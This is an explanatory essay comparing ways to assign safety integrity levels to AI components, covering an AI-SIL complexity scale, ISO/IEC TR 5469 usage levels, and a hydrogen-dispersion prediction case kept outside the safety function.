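The draft aviation standard's Level C limit applies equally to a five-input collision-avoidance network and a camera network, although engineers can prove much more about the five-input network. Diemert, Millet and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a scale that accounts for this difference. They combine the level that the hazard analysis gives to the function with a rating of how complex the network's task is. The result is an AI-SIL, which the developer uses to choose development and verification measures.

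The military standard MIL-STD-882E already grades software by both the severity of a possible accident and the amount of control the software has. If the worst outcome is catastrophic, software that acts on its own gets the strictest of five grades, while software that only supplies information for a person's decision gets the third strictest. Diemert and colleagues use complexity instead of autonomy.

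### Rating the task

Diemert and colleagues rate complexity by input entropy and output non-determinism. In information theory, entropy measures how unpredictable something is:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of input x and H is in bits. Suppose a road can be clear, snowy, foggy or under repair. If all four conditions are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If the road is clear 97% of the time and each of the other conditions has a 1% share, it is only 0.24 bits. By this measure the second road is much simpler, yet the network has to handle the same four conditions, and its developers will collect far fewer images of three of them.

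Nobody can calculate the entropy of camera images exactly, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible image. Slight sensor noise would also raise the entropy without making lane markings much harder to detect. In practice, an assessor has to choose a category, such as "low" for an input of a few numbers within known limits and "high" for images from a camera on open roads.

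Output non-determinism could mean that the same input produces different outputs, which does not normally happen in a trained network that no longer learns. It could also mean that the input does not determine which output is correct. For example, if 70% of the people labelling an image follow the temporary yellow lines through roadworks and 30% follow the old white ones, the correct answer has an entropy of 0.88 bits, compared with zero if everyone agrees. The second meaning is more useful in a safety argument because testers cannot count errors until they agree on the right answer.

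### Cars and aircraft side by side

An invented rule illustrates how such a scale can change priorities. It numbers the levels from 1 (ASIL A or DAL D) to 4 (ASIL D or DAL A). It adds one grade for a high-entropy input and another if people often disagree about the correct output, up to a maximum of 4, while QM functions stay at zero. Diemert and colleagues' table may give different grades. The numbers rank levels only within one industry, so sharing the number 2 does not make ASIL B equal to DAL C.

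| Network | Level of the function | Input | Correct output | Grade before | Grade after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, attentive driver | QM | camera images | usually clear | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian detection, attentive driver | ASIL B | camera images | usually clear | 2 | 3 |
| Lane keeping, no attentive driver | ASIL D | camera images | usually clear | 4 | 4 |
| Cruising-altitude advice | DAL D | flight data | calculable | 1 | 1 |
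| Air traffic detection, with pilot | DAL C | camera images | usually clear | 2 | 3 |
| Small collision-avoidance network | DAL B (assumed) | five numbers | calculable | 3 | 3 |

The air traffic detector and the small collision-avoidance network get the same grade, although their functions have different levels. This seems sensible because a failure of the collision-avoidance network would do more harm, but its developers get more assurance from the same effort.

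The rule works badly at the top of the scale. Lane keeping without an attentive driver is already at grade 4, so the complexity of its input cannot raise its grade, and a camera network would get the same grade as a simple ASIL D network with three inputs. A scheme with a fixed top grade cannot distinguish simple networks from complex ones for the functions where failure does the most harm. A regulator could add a grade above 4, or refuse to let a complex network perform a grade 4 function by itself.

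### Grading by use and by technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI by its role in the system and by how well existing standards fit the technology. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The table applies the report's six usage levels to different uses of a lane-keeping network.

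| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | Steers while nobody watches the road |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | Helps diagnose a faulty lane sensor |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can decide automatically | Helps engineers tune a conventional steering controller |
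| B2 | Development tool for a function that cannot | Helps engineers design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Steers gently, with a force limiter and the driver as protection |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Records worn lane markings for the road authority |

The other axis consists of the three technology classes that the new edition of IEC 61508 also uses. A lane-keeping network can span more than one class. The C++ libraries that run it can be class I, because engineers can review them under existing standards, while the trained model is more likely class II or III.

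The report's table assigns one of three outcomes to each of the 18 combinations of six usage levels and three classes. In eight combinations (all of class I, and level D in every class), developers apply the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards. In the other five class II combinations, they have to assemble an "appropriate set of requirements" using the report's later chapters. For the other five class III combinations, no adequate methods are known, according to the report. A class II network that steers unattended (A1) therefore gets the same entry as one that steers gently under a driver's supervision (C), although their requirements may differ.

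TR 5469 does not use the function's integrity level as an axis. An A1 network may support a SIL 1 function or a SIL 4 one, so the developer has to keep track of that level separately. For lane keeping without an attentive driver, the invented AI-SIL rule gives grade 4, the strictest set of measures, while TR 5469 gives A1 with class II or III. Under that classification, the developer must find additional methods and may discover that none are adequate.

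Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects to TR 5469's conception of AI. The report often describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin's counterexample is a series of NASA experiments with adaptive flight control. In one, pilots of an MD-11 airliner used their normal controls while a neural network translated their inputs into changes in engine thrust. The network's output was a command, and sensors fed the aircraft's response back to the network. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469's considerations do not automatically apply to such feedback loops.

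A lane-keeping network that reports the lane's position to a conventional controller fits the report's description quite well, while one that turns images directly into steering commands looks more like NASA's controller. The MD-11 network also kept learning in flight, which TR 5469 allows only at level D.

### A team that chose the lowest usage level

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the AI out of the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes this approach for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. Hydrogen can ignite once it makes up about 4% of the air, and at that limit an emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. Ordinary sensors show only the current concentration. The AI system estimates how fast hydrogen is leaking and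 forecasts how the cloud will spread, with confidence bounds, so that operators can act before the shutdown starts.

The team classified the system as usage level D because a conventional controller triggers the shutdown regardless of what the AI predicts. The controller and the AI may read the same sensors. Other software checks the AI's inputs and monitors for unfamiliar data. A fault in that software could cause unnecessary action but could not disable the shutdown.

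The measured accuracy suggests that keeping the AI out of the shutdown was wise. The predicted hydrogen concentration was off by about 0.018 on average. If that is a fraction of the air by volume, the error is 1.8 percentage points, so the actual concentration could easily exceed the 4% limit when the forecast is 3%. The team also had no open data from a ship's compartment and tested the system on hydrogen releases in an open-ended channel. At level D, neither weakness prevents the shutdown from working.

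Whether the system belongs at level D is debatable. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, as early warnings do when they help operators avoid a shutdown. Suppose the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands and normally has to act once a year. If operators trusted overly reassuring forecasts and demands rose to five a year, dangerous failures would become five times as frequent without any change to the shutdown. The team could answer that the shutdown's design should already allow for a higher demand rate. At level C, however, the AI would lose the option of learning in service, which Flehmig and colleagues count among the advantages of level D.

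The hydrogen design is hard to apply to lane keeping because a conventional controller can compare a gas reading with 4% but cannot find a lane in an image. Flehmig and colleagues similarly say that a conventional controller might not reliably handle the unstructured data of systems that divide images into regions. Lane keeping therefore cannot reach level D without either an attentive driver or another sensor that can locate the lane.

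### From technical report to specification

TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, though Ladkin warns that courts may still treat such documents as evidence of good professional practice. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a technical specification in several parts. DIN lists Part 1 as containing the requirements, for use with existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the scope remains that of TR 5469, with details on machine learning and general advice on how security threats can affect safety.

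ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still under development when Flehmig and colleagues wrote their paper. The ballot on the committee draft of Part 3, which will contain examples, ended on 11 April 2026. The delay matters for the lane-keeping network because its developer would need the specification under the 2025 draft of IEC 61508 if the model is in class II.

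### Measured performance and a second scale

Neither scheme starts from measured performance. A network that misplaces the lane in one image in 100 gets the same AI-SIL and usage level as one that does so in one image in 10,000. This is normal for software, where developers meet higher SILs by using more rigorous techniques, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes. But developers of a camera network expect errors to remain, so they also need a limit on the error rate, like the one BMW's framework derives from the risk to the whole vehicle.

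The best argument for a complexity rating is that a varied task needs more evidence to support the same claim. Suppose a network may err in at most one case in 1,000 under each of its operating conditions. For a single condition, about 3,000 error-free cases are enough at 95% confidence. A developer who wants 95% confidence in all conditions at once needs about 17,500 such cases for four conditions and 267,000 for forty, because each condition needs its own tests and a stricter confidence level. Nobody can list all the conditions on an open road, which is a reason to also demand more work on requirements and data.

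Without a separate integrity level for AI components, the entry on AI in IEC 61508 can be read as treating very different networks alike. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads it as advice against any AI at SIL 2 or above, which is broader than Braband and Schäbe's reading. The paper lists the properties that AI may compromise, including correctness against the specification, understandability, predictable behaviour and a testable design. A small network with a reference algorithm can keep several of these, while a network that processes camera images loses most of them, so the same advice for both is hard to defend.

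Complexity ratings still depend on who makes them. An assessor who thinks people would often disagree about whether a distant speck is an aircraft would move the traffic detector from grade 3 to grade 4 under the invented rule. Assessors could also dispute usage levels, as the hydrogen system shows. A trial could measure the disagreement by having two assessors independently sort 100 networks into low, medium and high complexity. Agreement on 70 would be only moderately good, since random ratings would agree on about 33.

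Ratings can also be used to indicate which SIL an AI system could achieve. In *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*, Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) have experts rate how far a system meets a list of requirements, and a model derives the SIL from those ratings. This is convenient for a developer choosing between designs, but the SIL is based on opinions, and a reader could easily mistake it for one supported by failure rates.

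The name AI-SIL could lead to a similar mistake. SIL 3 limits the probability of a dangerous failure to one in 1,000 demands, but an AI-SIL of 3 need not imply any failure rate. Under the invented rule, the same AI-SIL could describe a camera network in a SIL 2 function or a simple network in a SIL 3 function. A buyer who saw only the combined number might put the camera network into a SIL 3 function, where the permitted failure probability is ten times lower. Developers could prevent this by always stating the function's SIL and the complexity rating separately.

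Adler and Klaes describe an option in which the standards would keep the existing SILs, without a second scale, and add tables of measures for each kind of AI, with stricter measures at higher levels. At SIL 2, for example, a neural network that processes camera images would need different measures from a small numerical network. At any SIL, the new measures should be as effective for AI as the traditional ones are for programmed software. That will be hard to verify, because there is no public evidence of how much safer each level makes even conventional avionics software.
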